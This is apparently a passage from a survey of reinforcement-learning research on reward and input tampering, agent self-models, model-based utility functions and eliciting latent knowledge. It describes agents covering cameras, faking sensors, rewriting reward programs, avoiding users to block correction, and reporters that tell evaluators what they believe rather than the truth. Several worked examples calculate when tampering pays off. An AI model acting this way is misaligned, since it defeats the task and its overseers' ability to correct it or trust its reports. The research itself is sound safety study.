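Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict which action the agent took between two successive frames. The network makes a separate prediction from each square of a 9-by-9 grid and learns how much weight to give each one. The squares that show the effect of the action give the best predictions, so most of the weight goes to the squares showing the player's character. The network's estimate of the character's position was typically one or two squares off.

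That was accurate enough to help with exploration. Choi and colleagues gave their agent a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for reaching a situation for the $n$th time, with each situation defined by the character's position, the room and the score so far. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the average score rose from 13 to 6,635. With a stronger learning algorithm and longer training, it rose from 29 to 11,618.

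The method has trouble when actions have no effect. While the character is in mid-jump, for example, the frames don't show which button the agent pressed. Some games also have no character to find. In *Disentangling Controllable Object through Video Prediction Improves Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhong, Schwing and Peng found that separating out the controllable object improved scores in several games with such a character and made little difference in games without one. According to *Mega-Reward* (2019), earlier methods detect only what an agent controls directly and miss what it controls through something else.

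### Comparing an action with doing nothing

An agent can predict an event perfectly without having caused it. *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) gives the example of a two-legged robot that learned on flat ground what to expect from its own steps. Its predictions included the pull of gravity, so the robot would stumble on Mars.

Their solution is to compare each action with a null action, written $\varnothing$, such as pressing no button. If $x$ is the current observation and $X'(a)$ is the next observation after action $a$, the self-caused effect is

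$$\delta(a\mid x)=\mathbb{E}[X'(a)\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[X'(\varnothing)\mid x]$$

The agent learns to estimate this as it acts:

1. Take an action and record how the observation changes.
2. Use a neural network to predict the change that would have followed from doing nothing. This is the external part.
3. Predict the change for the chosen action with the same network, and subtract the external part. The remainder is the self-caused part.
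4. Adjust the network so that the two parts add up to the recorded change.

In Freeway, this separated the chicken's movement from that of the cars. In a harder test, the agent stood on a platform that rotated at random. Suppose the agent turns 5 degrees to the right while the platform turns it 5 degrees to the left. Its view doesn't change, but if it had done nothing, its view would have changed by −5 degrees, so the self-caused part is $0-(-5)=5$ degrees. The network recovered both movements even when they cancelled out, helped by the platform's colour, which showed which way the platform was about to turn.

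The method considers only how an action affects the next observation. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the method attributes the cart's motion to external causes even when the cart is still rolling from the agent's previous push. Wilkins and Stathis left delayed effects to future work.

They also assume that external events would be the same whatever the agent did, but this is false when other agents react to it. If a person steps back because the cleaning robot approaches, the subtraction counts the person's step as the robot's own effect, as if the person were one of its limbs. If the person reacts a second later, the method misses the robot's influence.

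A further assumption is that the agent chooses its actions using only what it observes. This would be false for recordings of a human operator who could see dirt that the camera missed, and the robot could again take a running brush as evidence of dirt.

### A body that can include a hammer

*Ego-Foresight* draws the line differently, counting as the agent's body whatever the agent can predict from its own planned movements. Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024), in *Ego-Foresight*, trained simulated robots to predict future camera images in the following way:

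1. A network compresses a few recent images into a list of numbers and divides the list into a large part for the scene and a small part for the agent.
2. A second network takes the agent's part and the planned actions, and predicts what the agent's part will be some steps later.
3. A third network draws the future image from the predicted agent's part and the old, unchanged scene part.
4. Training reduces the difference between the drawn image and the real one.

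The scene part comes from earlier observations, so information about anything that moves has to pass through the agent's part. That part is too small to describe everything that moves, so training fills it with what is easiest to predict from the actions, usually the robot itself. When Nunes and colleagues enlarged the agent's part, performance on the robot's task fell, possibly because the network was also predicting other objects.

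The robot first moves at random, a stage called motor babbling, because a robot that pursues reward from the start sees too few of its possible movements. Later, when the robot picks up a hammer, the network predicts the hammer's motion along with the arm's. But it treats a door that the robot pulls open as part of the scene, because the door's movement did not follow the robot's consistently from one attempt to the next.

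A robot with a fixed description of its body can't have this flexibility. *DIJE* (2025) notes that systems trained on a known robot structure cannot recognise newly attached tools.

Nunes and colleagues added this kind of prediction to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm and improved its results on 21 of 26 tasks, without making any worse. The advantage over other methods was larger in tasks that required tools. All the tests were in simulation, and the predicted images became blurry when the network predicted much further ahead than it had in training.

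### Robots that find themselves in a crowd

Recent work on physical robots goes further and builds a self-model, a learned model of the robot's shape and movement. *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing* (2025) also includes surface texture. Many of these methods assume that the robot is the only thing moving in the picture. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) notes that one of them relied on clean images against a white background, and tests that method with clutter and noise.

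A robot that shares a room with others first has to find out which body is its own. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a humanoid robot its joint angles, the direction it was facing, and images from a fixed camera in front of it. Ordinary image software outlined two bodies in each image, and no one told the robot which was its own.

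One of the two outlines always matches the robot's joint angles at that moment, while outlines from other moments probably won't. The network learns to give a higher score to the image taken at the same time as the joint readings than to images from other moments. It can do this reliably only by using the outline that changes with the joints.

The trained network picked the right body 99.7 per cent of the time when the other body was human, and 99.5 per cent when it was an identical robot in simulation. General-purpose models did much worse on the same task. GPT-5.5, since superseded, scored 43 and 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

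Chen and colleagues then used the chosen outlines to train a three-dimensional self-model. With this model, the robot reached a small lamp in 44 of 50 trials. In 10 of 14 harder trials, it put its arm through a round hole 20 centimetres wide to reach a lamp on the other side.

The accuracy of the self-model depends on the robot having correctly identified its own body. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines was 0.90 when the training outlines were correct, 0.87 when a tenth of them belonged to the other body, and 0.11 when half did.

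These tests involved only two bodies at a time. Chen and colleagues made the simulated pairs by randomly combining outlines from separate sets, so neither robot reacted to the other. A twin that copied the robot's posture would be much harder to distinguish from the robot itself, because both outlines would fit the joint angles.

Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a self-model can match camera images and still have the joints in the wrong place, so they also measured the position of the arm's tip. On a real arm with six joints, their model's median error was 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated standard model. Even an accurate model goes out of date as the hardware wears out or someone replaces a part. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, finds that current safeguards mostly don't cover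 changes to the body and its model.

### Upkeep, danger and several senses

In *Embodiment without Body*, Ma (2025) suggests that an AI system with a sense of owning its body might be more adaptable, transparent and safe. Ma counts any boundary through which a system interacts with the world as a body, so a body can be virtual. Ma's examples are clearer explanations and fewer invented statements, but one could make a similar case about tampering. An agent with a body has to maintain it, can damage it, and usually has several senses that faked input would have to fool.

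The need for upkeep rules out nonstop tampering, but an agent can still tamper between rounds of upkeep. Suppose the cleaning robot's battery lasts 50 steps and takes 10 steps to recharge, and the robot needs a clear view to find the charger. If it holds up its picture until the battery dies, it earns 1 per step, or 50 in total. If it takes the picture down whenever it needs to recharge, it earns 1 on 50 of every 60 steps, an average of 0.83. That is still more than a robot earns by cleaning for 0.8 per step, which averages 0.67 because it must recharge too.

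Danger can be a stronger deterrent. If a robot that can't see has a 1 per cent chance per step of a fall that destroys it, it can expect to earn about 100 from the picture, compared with 800 from cleaning for 1,000 steps. The deterrent weakens if the robot first parks in a quiet corner. If that lowers the risk to 1 in 10,000 per step, it can expect about 950 from the picture. A robot that falsifies only the reward, without covering its camera, can still see, so it doesn't face the danger of moving blind.

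Tampering takes longer when the robot has several senses to fake. Suppose the robot gets its reward only if the camera, a dust sensor and a sensor in the brush all indicate a clean floor, and it needs 10 steps to fake each one. Over $T$ steps, tampering yields a reward of $T-30$ and cleaning yields $0.8T$, so tampering is better for the robot only if it has more than 150 steps left. A robot that plans for a whole working day would easily exceed that. It might also find a wire that carries all three signals, which could let it fake them all at once.

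Even agreement between the senses can mislead. In the rubber hand illusion, which Ma describes, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible fake hand at the same time. Many people start to feel that the fake hand is theirs because the stroking they see matches the stroking they feel.

### Rewards tied to bodily needs

Homeostatic reinforcement learning takes the argument further by making the body the source of the reward. As with Metoyer's agent, the reward comes from reducing a drive, $D_t$, which here measures how far quantities such as charge and temperature are from healthy values that the designer has chosen. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the total over an unlimited future is

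$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The weights in the last term add up to 1, so the total is the starting drive minus a weighted average of all later drives. The agent does best by keeping its body close to the healthy values.

This limits the gain from tampering. Suppose the drive starts at 0.5 and ordinary upkeep would keep it at 0.05 on average. A robot that doesn't tamper then earns 0.45, and tampering could raise that to at most 0.5. A modest risk or drawback would outweigh the difference.

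But the robot measures its needs only through sensors. If it jams its battery gauge at "full", the measured drive for charge stays at 0 and the robot gets the maximum reward available from this need. Under this formula, it loses nothing when the real battery runs flat, unless the designer adds a penalty for shutting down. With a large enough penalty, the robot would keep itself charged, like Ring and Orseau's survival agent. But the penalty wouldn't make it clean the floor, so the designer would still have to reward cleaning separately, and the robot could again gain by covering its camera.

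Animals also learn about their needs through internal signals. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports an experiment in which mice could press a lever to activate their own hunger neurons. Mice that had trained with food available kept pressing when there was none. Well-fed mice that had trained without food hardly pressed. The hunger signal apparently made food more rewarding without being rewarding in itself, and the lever acquired value as a result. An artificial signal could therefore influence what the mice worked for without changing how much food their bodies needed.

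### Olds and Milner's rats

The best-known evidence that a body is not enough comes from experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains. James Olds noticed that one rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). Olds and Peter Milner reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), and Olds reviewed later experiments in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958).

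In the basic experiment, a rat stepped on a pedal and received a shock to its brain lasting at most half a second. It got no other reward. Rats whose pedal did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and at most about five times an hour after that. With electrodes in the most effective places, rats pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

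Olds first considered that the rats might not want the stimulation, and that a small box might simply produce a compulsion to press. But other rats learned to run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day, before any stimulation that day, took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. In another test, the rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats put up with more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

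These results also bear on homeostatic reward. Many psychologists at the time held that all reward was the reduction of a drive such as hunger. Olds argued that the experiments greatly weakened this theory, since adding stimulation to the brain was rewarding in itself. But he also reports that the appeal of the stimulation often varied with drives such as hunger, and that rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down when they could press the lever all day. One of these rats pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but only 1,000 times in a whole day of free access. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no such limit.

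So pain, fatigue and hunger did not reliably stop animals from stimulating their own reward systems. But the experimenters gave the rats access and a pedal that worked at once, so the rats did not have to find a way into their own brains. This setup is closer to Metoyer's reset button than to the situation of a robot that has to invent a way to tamper. The electrodes also acted inside the brain instead of falsifying what the rats saw. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what an animal may do once it has access to its reward, but only weak evidence about whether it would seek that access.

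A robot's body can help it tamper with its own inputs. REALab's simulated agents tampered with their feedback by carrying blocks around a room. Chen and colleagues' humanoid used its self-model to reach a lamp through a hole, and it could use the same kind of planning to move its hand to a camera lens.

### Why the goal stays the same

Nunes and colleagues' training method shows why better knowledge of the body doesn't change what an agent pursues. In the version built on a standard algorithm, the whole system minimises

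$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ef}}$$

The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each action, and the policy learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates. The second term, with weight $\beta$, measures errors in predicting images of the robot's own movement and doesn't include the reward. If a picture in front of the lens produces a reward of 1, the critic learns that the picture is worth 1, however well the robot predicts its own arm's movement. The robot might even learn to use the picture sooner, since the method helped most in tasks with tools.

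Rewarding the robot differently for changes it causes itself would not help either. Dirt disappears from the camera image both when the robot sweeps the floor and when it holds up the picture. Either way, the dirt would have stayed in view if the robot had done nothing, so Wilkins and Stathis's method attributes both changes to the robot. If the designer withheld reward for self-caused changes, the robot would also get no reward for cleaning.

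A self-model could still help if the designer changed the rule for giving the reward. A picture in the robot's hand moves with the arm, so *Ego-Foresight* might treat it as part of the body, as it did the hammer. The scoring program could then withhold the reward whenever the robot's body fills the camera's view. This would catch a picture that the robot is holding, but probably not one taped to the lens, because that picture would stay still in the image, like the scenery.

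## Defining the goal over a learned model instead of over observations

A cleaning robot that understands its body and its camera will still hold up a picture of a clean floor if its reward depends on the camera image. Hibbard proposed giving such agents a model-based utility function instead. The agent learns a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then judges each possible future by the state of the world it infers from the model. A robot with this goal predicts that holding up the picture will produce a clean image but leave the floor dirty, so it gains nothing by doing so, because only the floor affects its score.

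Hibbard took the idea from human motives. As he wrote, he could neither see nor hear his dogs, so he inferred from the silence that they were resting in the kitchen and was satisfied. A film on television gives viewers false observations, but they use these to update a model of a make-believe world, not their model of the real one.

### From history to utility

The first step is to choose a model. If $h$ is the history of actions and observations, the agent picks the program

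$$q^*=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is the prior weight of program $q$, which is larger for shorter programs, and $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ produces the observations in $h$ given the actions in $h$.

The chosen program has internal states that don't appear in the history, such as whether there is dirt under the desk. In the second step, the agent averages its utility over every series of internal states $z$ that the program might have gone through:

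$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q^*)\,u_{q^*}(h,z)$$

If a clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, and the robot's model gives a 90 per cent chance that the floor is clean, the utility is 0.9. For this to work, the history has to include actions, because camera images alone might not distinguish a clean floor from a picture of one. A history that also records the robot's arm raising a picture does distinguish them.

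### Three hidden bits

Hibbard's first example is a world of three bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which change at every step:

$$s_t=r_{t-1}\oplus v_{t-1}\ \text{ with probability } 0.99,\qquad r_t=s_{t-1},\qquad v_t=r_{t-1}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, a disturbance gives $s$ the opposite value. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. One bit of its action, $a$, is a guess, and another switches on a delusion box that replaces both observations with values the agent chooses.

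The designer has to state the goal before the agent has a model, so the designer can't refer to $r$ by name in the goal. In Hibbard's version, utility is 1 when $a$ equals the environment variable that the agent does not observe, and 0 otherwise.

At first the agent only explores. Without disturbances, the two observed bits usually run through a repeating sequence of seven steps. Two bits have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps, so the model needs a third bit. When the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the sequence usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption, so the position in the sequence must be stored outside the observations. Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the correct model, although a run of coincidences could mislead it. The goal then specifies $r$ as the only bit in the model that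 the agent does not observe.

An agent that leaves the box alone can guess perfectly, because the $s$ it saw at the last step is the $r$ it has to match now. If it overwrites its observations, it has to work out $r$ from what it saw before it began overwriting, and disturbances it cannot see make its guesses less reliable. The chance of no disturbance in $k$ steps of overwritten observations is $0.99^k$. The chance of a correct guess falls more slowly, because each disturbance makes $r$ wrong in only four of every seven later steps, and two errors can cancel. When $k$ is a multiple of 7, the chance of a correct guess is $\tfrac12\,(1+0.98^{4k/7})$.

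| Blind steps | Chance of no disturbance | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 7 | 93% | 96% |
| 70 | 49% | 72% |
| 700 | 0.1% | 50% |

After 700 blind steps, the agent does no better than chance. Using the box gains it nothing, since the box changes what the agent sees but not $r$. Hibbard proves that this agent will not use the box once it has the right model.

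In a second example, the agent does observe the bit that matters, which makes the contrast with observation-defined goals clearer. The bit takes a new random value every fourth step and stays the same in between, and the agent scores 1 whenever its previous guess matches the bit. With clear observations, the agent is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. If it blinds itself, the average falls to 0.5. If the designer had instead defined the goal over the observation, the agent could write its last guess into the observation and score 1 at every step.

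### Where the protection ends

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples prove nothing about a broad class of agents. The protection also depends on unpredictable disturbances, such as people walking into the office with muddy shoes. If these never happened, every figure in the table would be 100 per cent, and an agent that had learned the model would lose nothing by blinding itself.

The goal must also match something in the agent's learned model, which does not exist yet when the designer writes the goal. Hibbard's first example would fail if the learned model had no unobserved variable, or had two. For a realistic goal such as keeping a man named John Smith healthy, the designer would have to describe John Smith and health well enough for the agent to find both in whatever model it learns. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard expects designers to know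 enough about the physical world to write such descriptions, and concedes that the method cannot work where they know nothing.

In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) adds that the agent's model must be accurate. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. He describes such failures as serious and much simpler than wireheading.

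A goal defined over the state of the world can still be a goal about sensors, because the sensors are part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a utility function that looks up what the reward sensor reports in each state. An agent with this goal has a perfectly good model and uses it to find the states in which the sensor reports the maximum. To rule this out, the designer needs a utility function that ignores the condition of the sensor. If $\check s$ is the rest of the state, the value of an action is then

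$$V(a)=\sum_{\check s}B(\check s\mid a)\,u(\check s)$$

where $B$ stands for the agent's beliefs about what its action will lead to. Tampering with the sensor no longer appears in the formula. But the designer has to know which part of the model represents the sensor and which part represents the floor.

### Utility from the whole history

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a related design in which the agent computes its utility from its whole history of actions and observations. Dewey called this observation-utility maximisation, a slightly misleading name because the utility also depends on actions. The utility function could, for example, assign no value to any clean image that arrives after the robot's arm has moved to the lens.

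Everitt and colleagues show that a function of this kind can always prevent input tampering in principle, provided some fixed rule of behaviour reliably does the task. The function rewards the agent only as long as it has followed the rule. In one of their gridworlds, it would reward the agent if it takes one step up, walks to the right and then stops. They point out that this is rarely useful, since a designer who knew the rule could program the agent to follow it. A more useful function would have to detect a clean floor after any series of actions, including some that no one foresaw.

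Dewey also described value learners, which start out unsure of their own utility function and learn about it from experience. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, such an agent judges each possible future by the utility functions it would then consider likely:

$$V(a)=\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

The post's example is a drone that can bring a sandwich to your workplace or your home. Suppose the drone assigns equal probability to each address being the one you want, and a correct delivery is worth 1. Flying straight to either address has an expected value of 0.5. If the delay from asking you first subtracts 0.1, asking has an expected value of 0.9, so the drone has a reason to find out what you want.

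The same formula can also reward the drone for influencing the answer. If the drone could make the evidence favor the nearer address, it would save time and still expect to be right.

### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* analyzes this danger in an agent that learns its utility function from rewards. In a chess example, the agent considers two utility functions, both of which give 0 for a neutral position. The first has probability 2/3 and gives −1 for a loss, while the second has probability 1/3 and gives +1. The agent can steer the game to a neutral position or a loss, and it can also tamper with its reward sensor so that the sensor always reads 1.

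Suppose the agent loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to report a reward of 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is possible only under the second utility function, so the agent will become certain that it was supposed to lose. It values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0, so it chooses to lose. Without further restrictions, an agent of this type behaves exactly like one that maximises reward, because every utility function consistent with a reward of $r$ gives the current state a utility of $r$.

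The remedy is to exclude actions that would bias the evidence. The agent makes two forecasts of its reward in each state $s$. One, $B(r\mid s)$, is its forecast of what the sensor will report. The other, $C(r\mid s)$, is what its current beliefs about the utility function imply. It may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r$$

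After a loss, the agent's beliefs about the utility function imply a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3. With the sensor fixed, the agent forecasts a report of +1 with certainty. The forecasts disagree, so the rule excludes the plan. The rule does allow the agent to lose with an honest sensor, but this is worth

$$\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times 1=-\tfrac13$$

and the agent prefers the neutral position.

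The agent can still learn under this rule. Seeing milk in a fridge should count as evidence that there is milk, but deciding to look should not. The rule forbids planning to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes, because you already know what you will see.

Under this rule, the designer doesn't need a list of forbidden actions or a way to read the agent's model, only a way to query its forecasts. But the two forecasts must agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and the suggested way to ensure this is to start from a few states that the designer knows are free of tampering. In a toy experiment with 20 states, two such states were enough. An ordinary agent always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum reward, while the restricted agent pursued its best estimate of the true utility. Under most settings, the rule permitted only states with an accurate sensor.

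The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, so it does not show what would happen over a whole working day. The rule also misses some broken sensors. In the neutral chess position, both utility functions give 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test. The agent might also consider a utility function equal to the sensor's reading. No reward can contradict this function, just as no reward could contradict the proximal hypothesis in Cohen's magic box, so the designer must leave it out or give it a very low prior weight.

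### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which incentives each of these designs removes. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards, and circles everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

A diagram of the cleaning robot needs a square for its first action and circles for the floor, the lens and the next camera image. One arrow runs from the action to the floor, because the robot can sweep, and another from the action to the lens, because the robot can cover it. Arrows run from both the floor and the lens to the image, and from the image to a diamond for the reward. The action can therefore reach the reward by two routes:

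$$\text{action}\to\text{floor}\to\text{image}\to\text{reward}$$

$$\text{action}\to\text{lens}\to\text{image}\to\text{reward}$$

If the diagram is correct, an agent has no reason to influence something for the sake of reward unless that thing lies on a route from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The lens lies on such a route, so the robot may have a reason to cover it. The diagram is not enough to establish that it does, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

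Tampering with the reward function has a different diagram, in which the second route runs from the action through the scoring program to the reward. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. The agent scores every future state with the program it has now. If $\Theta_t$ is the scoring program at step $t$ and the agent is choosing at step $k$, its objective changes as follows:

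$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\text{becomes}\quad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The robot judges its plans by the program it has now, which its actions cannot change, so it gains nothing by rewriting the program. Suppose the robot has 100 steps left, earns 0.8 per step by cleaning, and could use one step to make the program always return 1. An ordinary reward maximiser expects 99 from rewriting the program and 80 from cleaning. Judged by the present program, rewriting uses up a step and leaves at most 79.2, so the robot cleans.

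In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested agents in a gridworld where an agent could change its reward rule by pushing around the words that defined it. The user wanted diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard agent learned to change the rule so that it was rewarded for collecting rocks. An agent that chose its actions using the current rule left the words alone. It received less reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds.

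### Letting people correct the reward

Designers also want to be able to change the scoring program themselves, and an agent that defends its current program might stop them. In another version of the gridworld, the initial program mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user on the way to the diamonds will correct it if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on squares that change the program. What it does depends on how it plans for later changes:

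| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both |
| Uses the current program and plans for the effects of later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the current program and plans as if it will never change | Passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent in the last row doesn't resist correction, because it plans without considering how a correction would change its later choices. The drawback is that it also won't protect its program from accidents. The result also assumes that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it was willing to cooperate.

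Alternatively, the agent can treat the right reward function as a fixed unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The agent then has an incentive to seek informative evidence, which is usually good, though Everitt and colleagues note that it might interrogate the user by force. The designer also has to specify how the corrections relate to the right reward function, and a mistake there could lead the agent to dismiss a correction it should accept.

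### Rewards computed from beliefs

None of these methods addresses a picture placed in front of the camera, which misleads the current scoring program as easily as a future one. To deal with this kind of input tampering, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of having the program score the agent's beliefs instead of the camera image.

The lens is still in the diagram, and the robot's action can still affect the lens, the image, the robot's beliefs and then its reward. But the beliefs also take account of the action. If the model is good, covering the lens makes the robot believe that the lens is covered, and the program can withhold the reward. The diagram can't show whether this happens, because it depends on what the beliefs contain and whether the program reads them correctly.

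The beliefs will contain the state of the floor only if that information helps the model make its predictions. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over parts of its view. A standard agent fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal. But the agent can also remove the pictures, so a model must track where the real diamonds are to predict future observations. If the pictures could never come off and nothing else depended on the diamonds, training the model to predict observations would not teach it to track them.

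Another difficulty is that retraining can change how the model stores its beliefs. One model might store a 90 per cent belief that the floor is clean as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and a retrained model might store the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A scoring program that reads the first number would then reward dirt. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent the retraining. As before, an agent that plans as if its model will never change has no such motive, but its designer still has to update the scoring program whenever the model changes.

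### Finding the intended thing in the model

Hibbard's agent had to find one unobserved bit among three. A large neural network may have billions of adjustable numbers, and none of them is labeled "clean floor". Ontology identification is the problem of locating what people care about in a model that describes the world in its own terms.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) begins with a case where a model's description of the world is easy to translate into a person's. The person thinks of a diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the model might record what is at every point in space. A program can translate by finding the diamond among those points and checking which of the person's three options fits. The paper is more concerned with models that work in ways people would not recognise as concepts at all, so that no short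 translation exists.

*The Pointers Problem* attributes the difficulty to human values, which depend on latent variables that people infer rather than observe directly. In its example, an AI system learns what someone wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that the pictures don't show. The person ranks this world level with an otherwise similar one, although they would care very much about the difference if they knew. Their judgements of pictures are therefore a poor guide to what they value. A variable in the person's model may also not correspond to anything in a more accurate model.

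*Natural Latents* (2025) offers some reason for optimism. It considers two agents whose models contain different latent variables and gives conditions under which one agent's variables are guaranteed to be functions of the other's. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee. The paper also points out that people manage to understand one another, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can recognise. But someone would have to check the conditions for each concept that matters, and even if a translation from the model to "clean floor" exists, training still has to find it.

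### The diamond and the tampered camera

Christiano and colleagues use the term *eliciting latent knowledge* for the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos they will like.

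A plan can look good because it keeps the diamond safe, or because it lets a thief take the diamond and makes the camera show one anyway. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. If people could extract from those calculations whether the diamond was still there, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

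So the designers add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. At least two reporters would do perfectly:

- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and translates it into the person's terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video.

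The two give the same answers when people are always right, but they disagree when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there and no person could tell it is gone. If training produces the human simulator, the system again has a reason to tamper with the camera, because a plan that fools people also gets a reassuring report.

Christiano and colleagues try many remedies and look for a possible case where each one fails. One remedy is to have a human operator invent ways to fool other people and then label the results truthfully. This defeats a reporter that copies an ordinary observer. But a reporter that makes the best possible inferences using human concepts would still score perfectly on the operator's examples, and it would miss tampering that relied on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

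Another remedy is to prefer simple reporters, which could favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. But if the predictor is big enough, that mapping could be more complex than the model of human reasoning.

A third idea is to prefer reporters that read the predictor's early calculations, before it has computed the final video. This could fail if a skilled robber tampers with the camera first and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor could then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the diamond is safe.

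These counterexamples show that the remedies can fail, but not how often they would. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could stop working on more capable ones.

### A theorem about feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this argument into theorems, again using causal influence diagrams. The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. Its version of the human simulator instead gives the best guess of the evaluator, which can be a person or a machine.

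If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that gets the highest possible score from the evaluator will provably simulate it. Suppose the evaluator judges 1,000 answers and gets 10 of them wrong, always because a picture was covering the camera lens. An agent with perfect knowledge that always answers honestly scores 990, while an agent that says what the evaluator believes scores 1,000.

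Removing the evaluator's mistakes from training isn't enough. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, the two agents score the same in training, so a method that selects agents only by their training scores may produce either one. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem remains even when translating between their descriptions is trivial.

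The theorem shows that such a method may produce the wrong agent, but not how likely this is. It also does not rule out methods that favour one capable agent over another, for instance by examining what happens inside the agents.

### Looking inside the predictor

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one entry to a contest for solutions. The entry uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, so the designers could reward reporters that give different answers. This would rule out the simplest human simulator, but a reporter could also pass by responding to some other difference between the two worlds, such as whether anyone had touched the camera's wiring.

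*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality, tells the model how good each evaluator is, and asks it in deployment to answer as if for an ideal one. The paper cites earlier work that found patterns inside language models that track whether a statement is true, so the model may often have the knowledge it needs. The method is weakest where the model must generalize from the best evaluator in training to an ideal one. The model could learn to predict what increasingly careful people would conclude from the video, but even a very careful person can't see behind a picture.

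The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* looks for unusual causes inside the predictor to try to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay in the vault from predictions that it will only appear to. For the cleaning robot, the designers would record how its model normally predicts a clean image, with the brush removing the dirt, and raise an alarm when the model reaches that prediction another way. They would not first have to find how the model represents a clean floor. But a new mop would also be an unusual cause of a clean image, so they would still have to decide which alarms mattered.

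## How learned world models fail in practice

Hibbard's proposal works only if the agent has an accurate model of the world. The models that agents learn today contain errors, and an agent that plans with a flawed model tends to choose plans that depend on those errors. As with input tampering, the agent expects a high reward but does not complete the task. Unlike a robot that covers its camera lens to get reward, however, this agent does not receive the reward it expects.

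### How a Dreamer agent works

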